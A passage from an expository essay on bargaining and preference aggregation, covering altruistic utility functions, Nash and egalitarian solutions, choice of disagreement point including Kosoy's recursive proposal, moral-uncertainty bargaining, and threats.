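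In a larger group without spite, it is enough that each person's shares for the others add up to less than 1. The matrix I − C then has a dominant diagonal: the diagonal entry in each row is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of such matrices to study when people who care about one another's utilities have well-defined preferences over who gets what.

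The dinner example comes from the decision analysts Bell and Keeney, who thought the circularity was a reason to exclude other people's altruism. Otherwise Alice would benefit once from her meal and again from Bob's pleasure at her pleasure. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, answer that we can solve the equations directly instead of following the rounds, much as game theorists look for an equilibrium without tracing an endless series of responses. This resolves the infinite regress, but a kind of double counting returns when a group adds up the full utilities.

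Strong concern for each other also doesn't make two people want the same thing. In the solution above, Alice weighs her personal utility against Bob's at 1 to a, while Bob weighs them at b to 1. If a and b are both 0.9, each still favours their own personal utility by 10 to 9. They would agree on every trade-off only if ab equalled 1, and then the equations have no unique solution.

### The most generous of five siblings

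Full utilities describe what people would choose, so a group adds these up under Harsanyi's theorem. But even if the group weights everyone's full utility equally, it can give their personal utilities unequal weight.

Take five siblings called Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus. Primus gives each of the others a share of 0.2, and the other four give each sibling 0.1. An extra unit of personal utility for one sibling adds that unit to the family's total, plus whatever it adds through the siblings who care about them. If P is the full effect of a unit for Primus, and S is the full effect of a unit for any of the others, then

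P = 1 + 4 × 0.1 × S

S = 1 + 0.2 × P + 3 × 0.1 × S

The solution weights are about 1.77 for P and 1.94 for S. The table shows how they change if Primus cares less and the other four stay the same.

| Primus's share for each sibling | Weight of Primus's personal utility | Weight of each other sibling's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 1.77 | 1.94 |

The most generous sibling counts least, and a completely selfish one would count most. If only one sibling can have a toy, Primus gets it only if it is worth at least 9% more to Primus than to anyone else, and the same will be true of the next toy. Each sibling therefore has a reason to care less about the others, or to pretend to. If all five stopped caring, their weights would be equal again, but they would have lost their concern for one another and gained nothing.

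Range normalization makes this worse. Suppose Alice counts Bob's full utility as much as her own personal utility, Bob cares only about himself, and each one's personal utility can be anything from 0 to 1. Alice's full utility is p_A + p_B and Bob's is p_B, so the plain sum is p_A + 2p_B. Alice's full utility can be as high as 2, so normalizing halves it to ½p_A + ½p_B, which splits her weight equally between her personal utility and Bob's. The sum becomes ½p_A + 1½p_B, and Bob's personal utility counts three times as much as hers instead of twice.

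One can defend these results. Primus's full utility rises by 0.32 when another sibling gets a toy worth 1 unit, while each of the others gains only 0.16 when Primus gets it. Primus therefore has a larger consolation than the others, and a group that tries to satisfy people's preferences should take that into account. On this view, the family is acting on Primus's real wishes, not punishing Primus. The incentive to seem selfish would then be a practical problem of getting honest reports, not a reason to change the objective.

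Whether this defence works seems to depend on why the group exists. If its purpose is to satisfy preferences, it is right to count generous preferences like any others. But if its members joined for mutual benefit, the arrangement is strange, because someone who already cared about the others would be a better partner yet get less than someone who joined without caring.

### Counting only personal utility

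Bell and Keeney proposed that members care only about one another's personal utilities, so that u = p + Cp. This removes the circularity but still leaves Primus at a disadvantage, because a unit of personal utility for Primus adds 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 to the family's total, while a unit for anyone else adds 1 + 0.2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.5. To make the siblings count equally, the group has to ignore their concern for one another and add up only their personal utilities.

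The main objection is that this ignores part of what people want. If Bob cares mostly about his daughter, a friend who cares about Bob will presumably want things to go well for her too. Similarly, Simon and colleagues prefer to include the other person's full utility because it captures that person's preferences as accurately as possible.

Leaving out altruism can even make the group reject something that all its members want. Suppose four relatives each add 0.3 of a child's utility to their own, and the child cares about nobody else. A birthday trip would raise the child's utility by 1 and lower each relative's personal utility by 0.28. Each relative's full utility would rise by 0.02, so all five would favour the trip. But the sum of personal utilities would fall by 0.12, so a group that counted only personal utilities would reject it.

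Adding up personal utilities is the same as adding up full utilities with each member weighted by 1 minus the total of the shares that others give that member. The child's weight is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and a negative weight allows the group to go against a preference that everyone shares. The siblings' weights are all positive, at 0.6 for Primus and 0.5 for each of the others, so their family can count only personal utilities without ever violating a unanimous preference. The remedy works well when concern is mild but fails when several people care a great deal about the same person.

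Spite is a reason to leave people's feelings about one another out of the group's objective. Suppose Alice gives Bob's utility a share of 0.2, but he hates her and gives hers a share of −2. In the equal-weight sum of their full utilities, her personal utility has a weight of (1 − 2)/1.4, or about −0.71, so the group would make her worse off just because Bob would enjoy it.

Heifetz and colleagues prove that under their condition, some set of positive weights on full utilities gives every personal utility a positive weight. Here, weights of 3 for Alice and 1 for Bob are enough, giving her dinner a weight of 0.71 and his a weight of 1.14. But the group would have to decide to count someone less because of their hatred, which neither the VNM axioms nor the Pareto conditions require.

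### When concern is enough without a common objective

People who care about one another sometimes don't need a group objective. Ray and Vohra consider people whose choices affect others only by making the chooser more or less happy. For instance, Alice's choice of dish matters to Bob only because he cares how much she enjoys it. Ray and Vohra prove that every equilibrium is then Pareto optimal, whether the people love or hate one another. The theorem assumes that the equations for full utilities behave well, both for the whole group and when some members' utilities are held fixed.

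With two people and fixed shares, each person's full utility rises with their own personal utility when ab is less than 1, so both choose what they enjoy most. Any other choices would lower somebody's personal utility and raise nobody's. If they love each other, this is worse for both. If each gives the other a share of −0.5, one may gain from the other's loss, but they can't both gain, because the sum of their full utilities is two thirds of the sum of their personal utilities and so falls with it.

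Ray and Vohra use an example from Ted Bergstrom to show what happens when hatred is too strong. Hatfield and McCoy both enjoy whiskey, and each subtracts twice the other's utility from his own, so ab is 4. According to the equations, each man lowers his own utility by drinking, so neither drinks and both have a utility of 0. If both drank a full unit, each would have a utility of 1/3.

Most group decisions don't fit this pattern, because people's choices also affect others directly. If Alice gives Bob some of her food, she changes his personal utility as well as her own. According to Heifetz and colleagues, direct effects like this one explain the inefficiency in earlier examples of people who care about one another.

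### Why separate agents need the same weights

Suppose Alice and Bob each have time they can spend on themselves or on each other, and each person's utility is the sum of what the two of them contribute to it. These utilities are additively separable. This assumption fails when contributions interact, as when two people offer to build the same bridge, or when someone cares about an average instead of a total.

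Suppose Alice can provide x for herself and y for Bob, where (x, y) is any point on the quarter circle x² + y² = 100. Bob has the same options with the roles reversed. If both are selfish, each provides 10 for themselves and nothing for the other. This is wasteful, since Alice could provide 1 unit for Bob by giving up only about 0.05 of her own.

Now suppose each gives the other a share of 0.75. Alice then weighs her personal utility against Bob's at 4 to 3, so she provides 8 for herself and 6 for him. Bob likewise provides 8 for himself and 6 for her, and each ends up with 14 units of personal utility. But Alice could give up 0.06 to provide about 0.08 more for Bob, and he could do the same for her. If both did, each would gain about 0.02. With equal weights, each would provide 7.07 for themselves and 7.07 for the other, and each would end up with 14.14.

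In general, if all the agents maximize the same weighted sum of their utilities, with positive weights, the result is Pareto optimal. Each agent contributes separately to the sum, so when every agent makes its own contribution as large as possible, the sum is as large as possible. Any change that helped one agent and hurt none would raise the sum further, so no such change exists.

The converse holds if each agent's frontier is smooth. If two agents use different weights, they choose points with different rates of exchange between the members' utilities. Both can then gain from a trade in which one agent shifts its choice slightly in favor of the first member and the other shifts in favor of the second. If the frontiers have kinks, agents with slightly different weights may still leave no such gains available.

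Agents who maximize a shared sum don't have to return help directly. Each helps whomever they can help most, so Alice can help Bob while Bob helps Carol and Carol helps Alice. The weights can also be unequal. If Alice and Bob both weight her utility at 3 and his at 4, each provides 6 for her and 8 for him. Alice ends up with 12 and Bob with 16, which is also Pareto optimal. So agents who act separately have a strong reason to share one set of weights, but this doesn't determine which set.

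### Why normalization is a poor way to choose them

No agent controls the others, and each will take part only if it expects to do better than it would alone. Normalizing everyone's utility and having each agent maximize the sum ignores how well each would do alone.

In the next example, Alice can use her effort to produce 1 unit of utility for herself or 3 for Bob. Bob can use his to produce 1 unit for himself or 1 for Alice. Either can also split their effort between the two. Without cooperation, each works for themselves, and they get (1, 1), with Alice's utility first. If they maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, the outcome depends on how her weight compares with his.

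| Alice's weight divided by Bob's | Alice works for | Bob works for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Bob | Himself | (0, 4) |
| Exactly 1 | Bob | Either | From (0, 4) to (1, 3) |
| Between 1 and 3 | Bob | Alice | (1, 3) |
| Exactly 3 | Either | Alice | From (1, 3) to (2, 0) |
| More than 3 | Herself | Alice | (2, 0) |

With equal weights, Alice gets at most 1, so she never gains from cooperating and may lose everything. Range normalization does a little better, giving (1, 3), but Bob gets all the benefit of cooperating. Alice's utility ranges from 0 to 2 and Bob's from 0 to 4, so each of her units counts twice as much as one of his. Variance normalization leads to the same outcome, with her units counting about 2.2 times as much as his if the four ways of assigning their efforts without splitting them are equally likely.

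Suppose instead that a full day of Bob's effort is worth only 0.9 to Alice. Under both kinds of normalization, each should still work for the other, but this gives Alice 0.9 instead of the 1 she would get by refusing. Since she controls her own effort, she can refuse, and Bob would then lose the 2 units he was going to gain.

The Nash solution makes both of them better off. In the original example, let s be the fraction of Alice's effort that she spends on Bob. If Bob spends all of his effort on her, her gain is 1 − s and his is 3s − 1. The product of these gains is largest when s is 2/3, which gives them utilities of (4/3, 2). Alice gains 1/3 and Bob gains 1, so the implied weights are 3 and 1.

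But the weights alone aren't enough to produce this result. As when they divided the 100 units, different choices tie for the highest sum, including one where Alice works entirely for herself and leaves Bob with nothing. No row of the table guarantees that both people gain, so they also have to agree on how Alice will divide her time. On the quarter circles, an agreement about weights would be enough, because each set of weights leads to only one action for each person.

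Agents who act separately should therefore first choose an outcome, using a rule that ensures everyone gains, and then derive the weights from that outcome if they need them. The case against normalization is strongest when members can leave. A parent dividing chores between two children might reasonably accept (1, 3), because the children can't refuse and one of them benefits a lot without making the other worse off.

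### When agents follow different fairness rules

Even agents who all want a fair outcome can fail to reach one if they have different ideas of fairness. Suppose Alice follows the Nash solution and spends two thirds of her effort on Bob. Bob maximizes the plain sum of their utilities, which is the same whether he works for Alice or for himself, and he works for himself. Alice ends up with a utility of 1/3 and Bob with 3. She is worse off than without cooperation, and Bob could have raised her utility to 4/3 and still had 2.

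*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for AI systems that different companies might train separately to negotiate for them. In its simplest example, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get utilities of (4, 1) if both choose Bach, (2, 2) if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher sum, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. The product of their expected utilities is highest if they let a coin toss that both can see choose the concert. If one player maximizes the sum and the other tries to help whoever is worse off, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

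The problem doesn't arise when the payoffs are symmetric, such as (3, 2) and (2, 3), because every rule that treats the players alike then selects the coin toss. Nor would any such rule select (1, 11) over (15, 10), since (1, 11) has both a lower total and a lower minimum. But in other asymmetric cases, several reasonable rules may remain.

In experiments by Stastny and colleagues, learning algorithms that usually produce cooperation failed in unequal games of this kind. The researchers then built agents that could follow more than one fairness rule and switch between them depending on how the other agent behaved. These agents cooperated significantly more. For example, if one agent accepts the sum or the egalitarian rule, and the other accepts the egalitarian rule or the Nash solution, they can settle on the egalitarian rule. But flexible agents are easier to exploit, because a partner who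 knows that an agent will accept several rules can insist on the one that benefits the partner most.

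## Choosing the disagreement point

When Alice and Bob divide 100 units, the Nash solution gives each of them their fallback, the amount they would get without an agreement, plus half of whatever remains. If their fallbacks are d₁ and d₂, Alice gets (100 + d₁ − d₂)/2 units. When both fallbacks are 0, each person gets 50. If Alice's fallback rises to 20 and Bob's stays at 0, she gets 60 and he gets 40, although neither the total nor their preferences have changed. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions give the same answers here, so Bob can't avoid this effect by proposing either of them instead.

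When one member's fallback improves, the others can lose more than that member gains. Suppose Alice and Bob can choose (90, 30), (60, 40) or a lottery between them, with Alice's utility first. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains over their fallbacks. If both fallbacks are 0, it is (90, 30), because 90 × 30 is more than 60 × 40. If Bob's fallback rises to 20, the solution becomes (60, 40), because 60 × 20 is more than 90 × 10, so Bob gains 10 and Alice loses 30.

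### How an agreement should respond when the point moves

A member whose fallback improves, while everyone else's stays the same, should not end up worse off. William Thomson studied this requirement in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* (1987). Bossert reports in *Disagreement point monotonicity, transfer responsiveness, and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (1994) that Thomson proved that the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all meet it. Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that nobody else should gain. The egalitarian solution meets this too, but the other two can violate it when there are three or more members.

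When Alice and Carol want X, Bob wants Y, and all three have fallbacks of 0, the Nash solution gives X a probability of 2/3. If Alice then finds an alternative worth 0.5 to her, the probability rises to about 0.79. Carol gains as much as Alice, although Carol's fallback is still 0. *On the sensitivity matrix of the Nash bargaining solution* (2007) gives a condition under which small changes have no such side effects.

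The egalitarian solution avoids the problem. All three gain 0.5 before Alice finds the alternative and 0.25 afterwards, so Carol loses exactly as much as Bob. The drawback is that the rule limits Carol's gain to 0.25, even though X now has a probability of 0.75, which would otherwise be worth 0.75 to her.

Bossert proves that equal losses of this kind follow from a fairness condition. If one member's fallback rises and another's falls, the first should not lose, the second should not gain, and no other member should gain more than the first or lose more than the second. With at least three members, only the egalitarian solution satisfies this condition along with continuity, a weak form of Pareto optimality, and the requirement that nobody fall below their fallback. Both the condition and the egalitarian solution require a common unit.

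Members may also be unsure what their fallbacks are. *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Bossert and Peters, 1999) describes a condition called disagreement point concavity, under which every member should be at least as happy to settle now, using expected fallbacks, as to wait until the uncertainty is resolved. The Nash solution can violate this condition. Suppose the group can reach (0, 80), (60, 50), (85, 0) and lotteries over them. Bob's fallback is 0. Alice's is 50 if she gets a job offer and 0 if she doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

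| | Settle now | Wait, no offer | Wait, offer | Average from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (60, 50) | (60, 50) | (67.5, 35) | (63.8, 42.5) |
| Egalitarian | (65, 40) | (53.3, 53.3) | (73.3, 23.3) | (63.3, 38.3) |

Under the Nash solution, Alice wants to wait and Bob wants to settle. Under the egalitarian solution, both do better by settling. Other axioms about uncertain fallbacks allow the Nash solution. For two people, *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) derives a family of rules that includes both solutions.

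Bossert and Peters also consider pessimistic members, who judge an uncertain gain by its smallest possible value. An agreement is efficient by that standard only if moving the disagreement point never raises one member's gain while lowering another's. If members are optimists, who judge an uncertain gain only by its largest possible value, no rule is efficient.

In *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms*, Hans Peters and Eric van Damme derive the Nash solution from axioms about changes in the disagreement point. They don't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected. Their main condition is that moving the disagreement point part of the way towards the agreement should leave the agreement unchanged. If Alice and Bob would each get 50 units when the disagreement point is (0, 0), they should also each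 get 50 when it is (20, 20).

De Clippel (2004), in *An Axiomatization of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, shows that only one other condition is necessary. The agreement should give every member at least what they would expect if one member, chosen at random, could take as much as possible while leaving the others at their fallbacks.

The proof for two people is short if the frontier has no kinks. Suppose a rule satisfying both conditions selects the point s. If the disagreement point moves almost all the way to s, the first condition keeps s as the agreement. The part of the frontier that is at least as good for both members as the new disagreement point is then short enough to be nearly straight. On a straight line, the random draw gives the midpoint on average, and the midpoint is Pareto optimal, so s must be the midpoint. The weights given by the frontier's slope at s therefore make the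 two members' weighted gains equal, which happens only at the Nash outcome.

The first condition doesn't by itself favour the Nash solution. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) combines it with the requirement that each member's payoff fall whenever someone else's fallback rises. These two conditions and some standard axioms leave only rules that divide the gains in fixed proportions, such as the egalitarian solution.

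### Six ways to set the point

All these axioms specify how a group should respond to a disagreement point it already has. Choosing one is a separate problem, and reasonable methods give different answers even in a simple case.

Suppose Alice and Bob farm neighbouring land on the same stream. Together they could produce 100 units and divide them as they like. An old contract makes Bob pay Alice for water, which leaves her with 55 units and him with 15. Without the contract, each would farm alone, and Alice would get 40 units and Bob 20. Each could also harm the other's harvest, at some loss to themselves. If Bob let his cattle into Alice's fields, she could still secure 30 units, but if she diverted the stream, he would get nothing.

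| Disagreement point | Alice's fallback | Bob's fallback | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
| Maximin payoffs | 30 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| Nash equilibrium | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Equal split of land and water, farmed separately | 32 | 28 | 52 | 48 |
| Neither exists, which both rate the same as having no crops | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| One of them, chosen at random, takes everything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

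The status quo is the easiest of these to observe, and starting from it ensures that nobody expects to lose by joining. But a refusal may not preserve the status quo. In an example from *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs 2008), the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over the candidate's tariff on European goods. If they fail to agree, the tariff stays the same, but the candidate loses its chance to join the Union. The larger objection is that the status quo protects every advantage people already have, however they got it. Alice keeps the benefit of the old contract even if her grandfather forged it. Anyone content with the status quo can also demand large concessions in return for any change.

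A member's maximin payoff is the most that member can guarantee whatever the others do. Using it as the disagreement point requires no prediction of anyone's behaviour, and because it is usually low, it leaves plenty of room for agreement. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, objects that in a large group, Alice's fallback becomes what she would get if everybody else tried to create the worst possible world for her. The calculation assumes this for each person separately, though it could hardly happen to everyone at once. Using maximin payoffs also gives a smaller share to people whom others can easily hurt. Bob's maximin payoff on the farm is 0 only because Alice could divert the stream, which she has no reason to do.

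A Nash equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing only their own action, is a more realistic guide to what self-interested people would do without an agreement, and it never gives anyone less than their maximin payoff. But there may be several equilibria. In the earlier choice between two concerts, going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both equilibria. In a third, both people randomize, and their expected payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3.

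| Equilibrium used as the disagreement point | Nash solution |
|---|---|
| Both choose Bach: (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Both choose Stravinsky: (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Both randomize: (4/3, 2/3) | (3, 1.5), a fair coin toss between the concerts |

Whoever picks the equilibrium therefore also picks the agreement. The method is also hard to apply to a group such as an electorate or the many users of one AI system, because it isn't clear which actions each member could take alone.

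The disagreement point could be a world without any of the members, which seems neutral because nobody in it has land, weapons or a contract. Kosoy points out that this choice fails if even one member wants nobody to exist. Every other outcome is worse for that member, so no agreement can improve on the empty world for everyone, and the group has to choose it.

Letting a randomly chosen member decide avoids having to work out what members could do alone, and it gives a small minority a small chance instead of none. It works well when a good compromise exists. If the options are (100, 0), (75, 75) and (0, 100), the draw gives each person an expected utility of 50, so both will agree to the compromise. However, the chosen member may be indifferent between options that matter a great deal to others. If Alice wants only a house for herself, her preferences don't determine whether Bob gets one,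 so his fallback is undefined.

An equal split of resources removes the effect of inherited advantages and lets members trade from there. In the farm example, it makes the shares nearly equal, but not fully, because Alice is the better farmer. But people with the same resources can still have very different needs, and some things, such as the decision whether to go to war, cannot be split.

### Kosoy's recursive proposal

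Kosoy suggests building the disagreement point from the agreements that smaller groups would reach. For one person, the optimum is whatever that person likes best. For a larger group, we leave out each member in turn and find the optimum for the others in a world where that member doesn't exist. A member's fallback is the lowest utility they get in any of these optima, including the one for the world without them. The group then applies the Nash solution with these fallbacks as the disagreement point.

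Each member's fallback is the lowest utility they get in any of the imagined optima. The group could reach any of these optima, and each one gives every member at least their fallback. Members usually do worst in the world from which they are missing, but if that world alone set each member's fallback, the fallbacks would come from different worlds, and there might be no single outcome that gave everyone as much as their fallback.

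To see how the proposal treats the objector who made the empty world a bad disagreement point, suppose the objector's utility is minus the number of people who exist. Alice is selfish, with utility 1 if she exists and 0 if she doesn't. The objector would rather not exist, and Alice doesn't care whether the objector exists, so we only have to work out whether Alice does.

1. **Leave out Alice.** The objector's favourite outcome is that nobody exists, so both have a utility of 0.
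2. **Leave out the objector.** Alice exists and has a utility of 1, while the objector's is −1.
3. **Take the lowest utility for each.** Alice's fallback is 0 and the objector's is −1.
4. **Apply the Nash solution.** If Alice exists with probability p, her gain is p and the objector's is 1 − p. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 1/2.

Now add Bob, who is selfish in the same way. Without Alice, he and the objector are in the situation just described, so he has a 1/2 chance of existing. Alice likewise has a 1/2 chance of existing without Bob.

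| Person left out | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Objector's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Objector | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Fallback (the lowest) | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If Alice and Bob each exist with probability p, the product of the three gains is p × p × (2 − 2p), which is largest when p is 2/3.

The pattern continues with n selfish people. Each of them gets 0 in the world where they are missing. The objector's fallback is −n, because all n people exist in the world without the objector. The product is pⁿ × n(1 − p), which is largest when p = n/(n + 1). The expected number of missing people is also n/(n + 1), so the objector removes fewer than one person on average, however large the group is.

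People who care about one another do better. Suppose Alice and Bob each want as many of the two of them as possible to exist. In the world without Alice, Bob still has a 1/2 chance of existing. Alice values that, so her fallback is 1/2 instead of the 0 it would be if she cared only about her own existence, and the same is true for Bob. The expected number who exist rises from 4/3 to 3/2.

Kosoy presents resistance to outliers as the proposal's most important advantage, but that protection fails when there are several objectors. With a single objector, the result is far better than an empty world. Extending the calculation to two selfish people and two objectors gives each selfish person a 1/3 chance of existing, and with ten of each the chance is about 1.5%. The chance falls because each objector's fallback already includes the concessions that the other objectors would win without that objector,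 while each selfish person's fallback stays at 0. If every objector's fallback were a world in which all the selfish people exist, the chance would be 50% in both cases.

### Imagining people away, and preferences about other people's lives

The proposal requires every member to have preferences about worlds in which they don't exist, and these preferences affect their shares. Suppose Alice and Bob divide 100 units. Alice rates not existing at 0, the same as getting nothing, but Bob dreads it and rates it at −20. With these ratings as their fallbacks, she gets 60 units and he gets 40. It is hard to see why Bob's fear of never having existed should reduce his share to ten units less than an equal split.

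It also isn't clear which world to imagine. If Carol is the village doctor, a world where she was never born may lack the patients she saved, while a world where she vanishes tomorrow still has them. These worlds can give the other villagers very different fallbacks.

One critic of the proposal worries that it treats making people disappear as acceptable. Kosoy answers that disappearance is only one of the outcomes considered, and that the group chooses it only if enough people want it strongly enough. But in the example, a single objector was enough to give every selfish person some chance of not existing. That chance is tiny in a very large group, but the selfish people have done nothing to deserve it.

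Kosoy also describes a version without imaginary worlds. Each member's fallback is what the group would do if it served only the others, with that member still present rather than removed. This makes sense for an AI that acts for many people, since it could serve any subset of them. But some members may then have fallbacks worse than death, because the others may want them to suffer.

Much of the trouble comes from counting some people's preferences about other people's lives. Kosoy accepts that it might be better to give little weight to Alice's preferences about Bob's life where they conflict with Bob's own. If the group ignored the objector's wish, every selfish person would certainly exist.

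This restriction excludes fewer preferences than counting only personal utility, a rule that could make a family reject a birthday trip all its members wanted. Under the restriction, the relatives' wishes still count because the child wants the trip too. But it would discount a family's wish that a son stop drinking. It can also be hard to apply. If Bob plays the drums at night, Alice's wish that he stop is partly about his life and partly about her sleep.

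### Members who cannot act alone

Some bargainers have no fallback because they can't act on their own. Moral theories are an example, when a person who is unsure which theory is right looks for a compromise between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat each theory as a bargainer and apply the weighted Nash solution, using the person's credence (degree of belief) in each theory as its exponent. Since no fact settles what would happen without an agreement, they look for a disagreement point that leads to sensible advice.

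One candidate for the disagreement point is the anti-utopia point, which gives each moral theory the value of its own worst option. Another is the random dictator point, which gives each theory the expected value, by its own measure, of following a theory drawn at random with probabilities equal to the person's credences. A third is a point fixed from outside, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best apart from morality. If there are only two options and two theories disagree about them, the Nash solution from the anti-utopia point is the same lottery the random dictator would use, so someone with 75% credence in one theory would follow it with a probability of 75%.

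With more options, the anti-utopia point can depend on a proposal that nobody would choose. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Abdullah must choose among four grant applications and is unsure whether to accept a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals or one that counts only humans. The products below assume equal credence in the two theories.

| Proposal | Value if all animals count | Value if only humans count | Product from (−50, 0) | Product from (10, 0) |
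|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 | 600 | 0 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 | 585 | 45 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | 0 | Excluded |

On both theories, the rat experiments are no better than any other proposal. But if they count towards the anti-utopia point, the first theory's fallback is −50, and Abdullah should give cash. Without that application, the fallback would be 10, and he should fund disease eradication. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only from the Pareto frontier, which solves this problem, though a new proposal on the frontier could still move the point.

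The choice also determines whether a theory with very low credence can take over. Suppose Heiyau has 99% credence in a theory that favours helping people and 1% in one that favours helping insects, and each theory assigns 1 to its favoured option and 0 to the other. With the anti-utopia point, (0, 0), as the disagreement point, helping insects gets a probability of 1%. If the first theory's utility at the disagreement point were −9 instead, the probability would be 10%, and at −99 it would be 100%. Scaling up all of the insect theory's utilities wouldn't give it more influence, because the Nash solution doesn't depend on their scale, so it can take over only if disagreement is much worse for the other theory.

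Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (*Ergo*), defend a bargaining approach with a different disagreement point. They divide a person's resources among moral theories in proportion to the person's credence in each. Without an agreement, the person spends each share as the corresponding theory recommends. They then use the Nash solution with equal exponents, because the shares already reflect credence.

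If Jane is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens, neither theory can gain from a trade, so she splits her money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had criticised their own version for treating such a split as no better than a lottery for the whole sum, although people who want to split their donations would rarely be as happy with a lottery. Under the new proposal, the split and the lottery are still equally good for both theories, but the split is what happens if there is no deal.

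When the theories' preferred projects work against each other, a trade can give a better result by each theory's standards. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her money that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets.

Value under the first theory: 10f − 10c + 3m

Value under the second theory: −10f + 10c + 3m

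If each theory's half of the money goes to the option it ranks highest, the effects cancel out and both values are 0. If all the money goes to malaria nets, both values are 3. The product of the gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets.

For indivisible choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of a share of the money. In one case, ten giraffes and twenty canaries are trapped in separate mineshafts that are about to flood. One theory values all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

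| Choice | All animals equal | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save all the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save all the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, so that 6 giraffes and 12 canaries survive | 16 ‎| 8 |
| Fair lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

The table follows the values that Kaczmarek and colleagues assign. Both theories prefer blocking neither shaft to the lottery, so they agree on it.

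The lottery is harder to accept when the theories can't reach a bargain. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The lottery gives a 10% chance that they push him. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant disagree among themselves about whether this is plausible, so they offer a second version in which the person takes the action most likely to be drawn, and so never pushes. This avoids the lottery, but the theories then bargain from a fallback that the person doesn't intend to carry out. The less credible theory also gets nothing in the trolley case, however often such a choice comes up.

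How the person groups decisions can matter as much as the fallback. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She gives equal credence to utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The choice about money matters more under utilitarianism, while the choice about killing matters more under common-sense morality.

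| Combination | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, the Nash solution is the second row, which is almost ideal for both theories. If she considers them separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which gives both theories an expected value of 0. The same can happen to a group of people who bargain over one issue at a time.

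This was one reason Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing the sum of the theories' values, weighted by credence. In the milder version they published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, they find the bargaining approach neither obviously superior nor "clearly inferior".

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that Jenny should bargain over the plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should choose the second row. The rule doesn't require her to plan every choice for the rest of her life, which nobody can do. But two people with the same beliefs and the same decisions ahead of them may get different advice because one can plan further ahead.

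## Threats, and rules that do not reward them

Suppose Alice and Bob have a dollar to split and get none of it unless they agree. Alice can also destroy $20 of Bob's savings at no cost to herself. Abram Demski, a researcher in the theory of rational agents, describes a case like this and points out that if the disagreement point includes the $20 loss, the Nash solution gives the whole dollar to the person who can destroy the money.

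The disagreement point is (0, −20), with Alice's payoff first. If she gets x of the dollar, she gains x and Bob gains 1 − x + 20. The product of their gains, x(21 − x), rises until x is 10.5, so with only a dollar to divide, Alice gets all of it. She would get all of it even if she had the power to destroy only $1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her about 95 cents. If Bob can also pay her out of his savings, the Nash solution gives her $10.50, which is the dollar plus $9.50 from him.

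None of the three tests for overriding a member detects what happens to Bob when he loses the dollar. His weight isn't zero, he avoids his worst outcome, which is to lose $20, and he ends up well above the disagreement point, but only because Alice has lowered it. If she couldn't hurt him, he would have 50 cents. Demski objects that when one person can take everything from another, whatever the victim keeps counts as a gain from the agreement under the Nash solution.

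Demski thinks this might be a reason to prefer rescaling rules, which don't use a disagreement point. But range normalization also responds to bad outcomes that nobody would choose. If the group lists the destruction of Bob's savings as a possible outcome, Alice gets the dollar again.

### Choosing threats before bargaining

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to people who can threaten each other. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe the model as a game with two stages:

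1. Each person independently chooses a threat, which is what they will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together produce the disagreement point.
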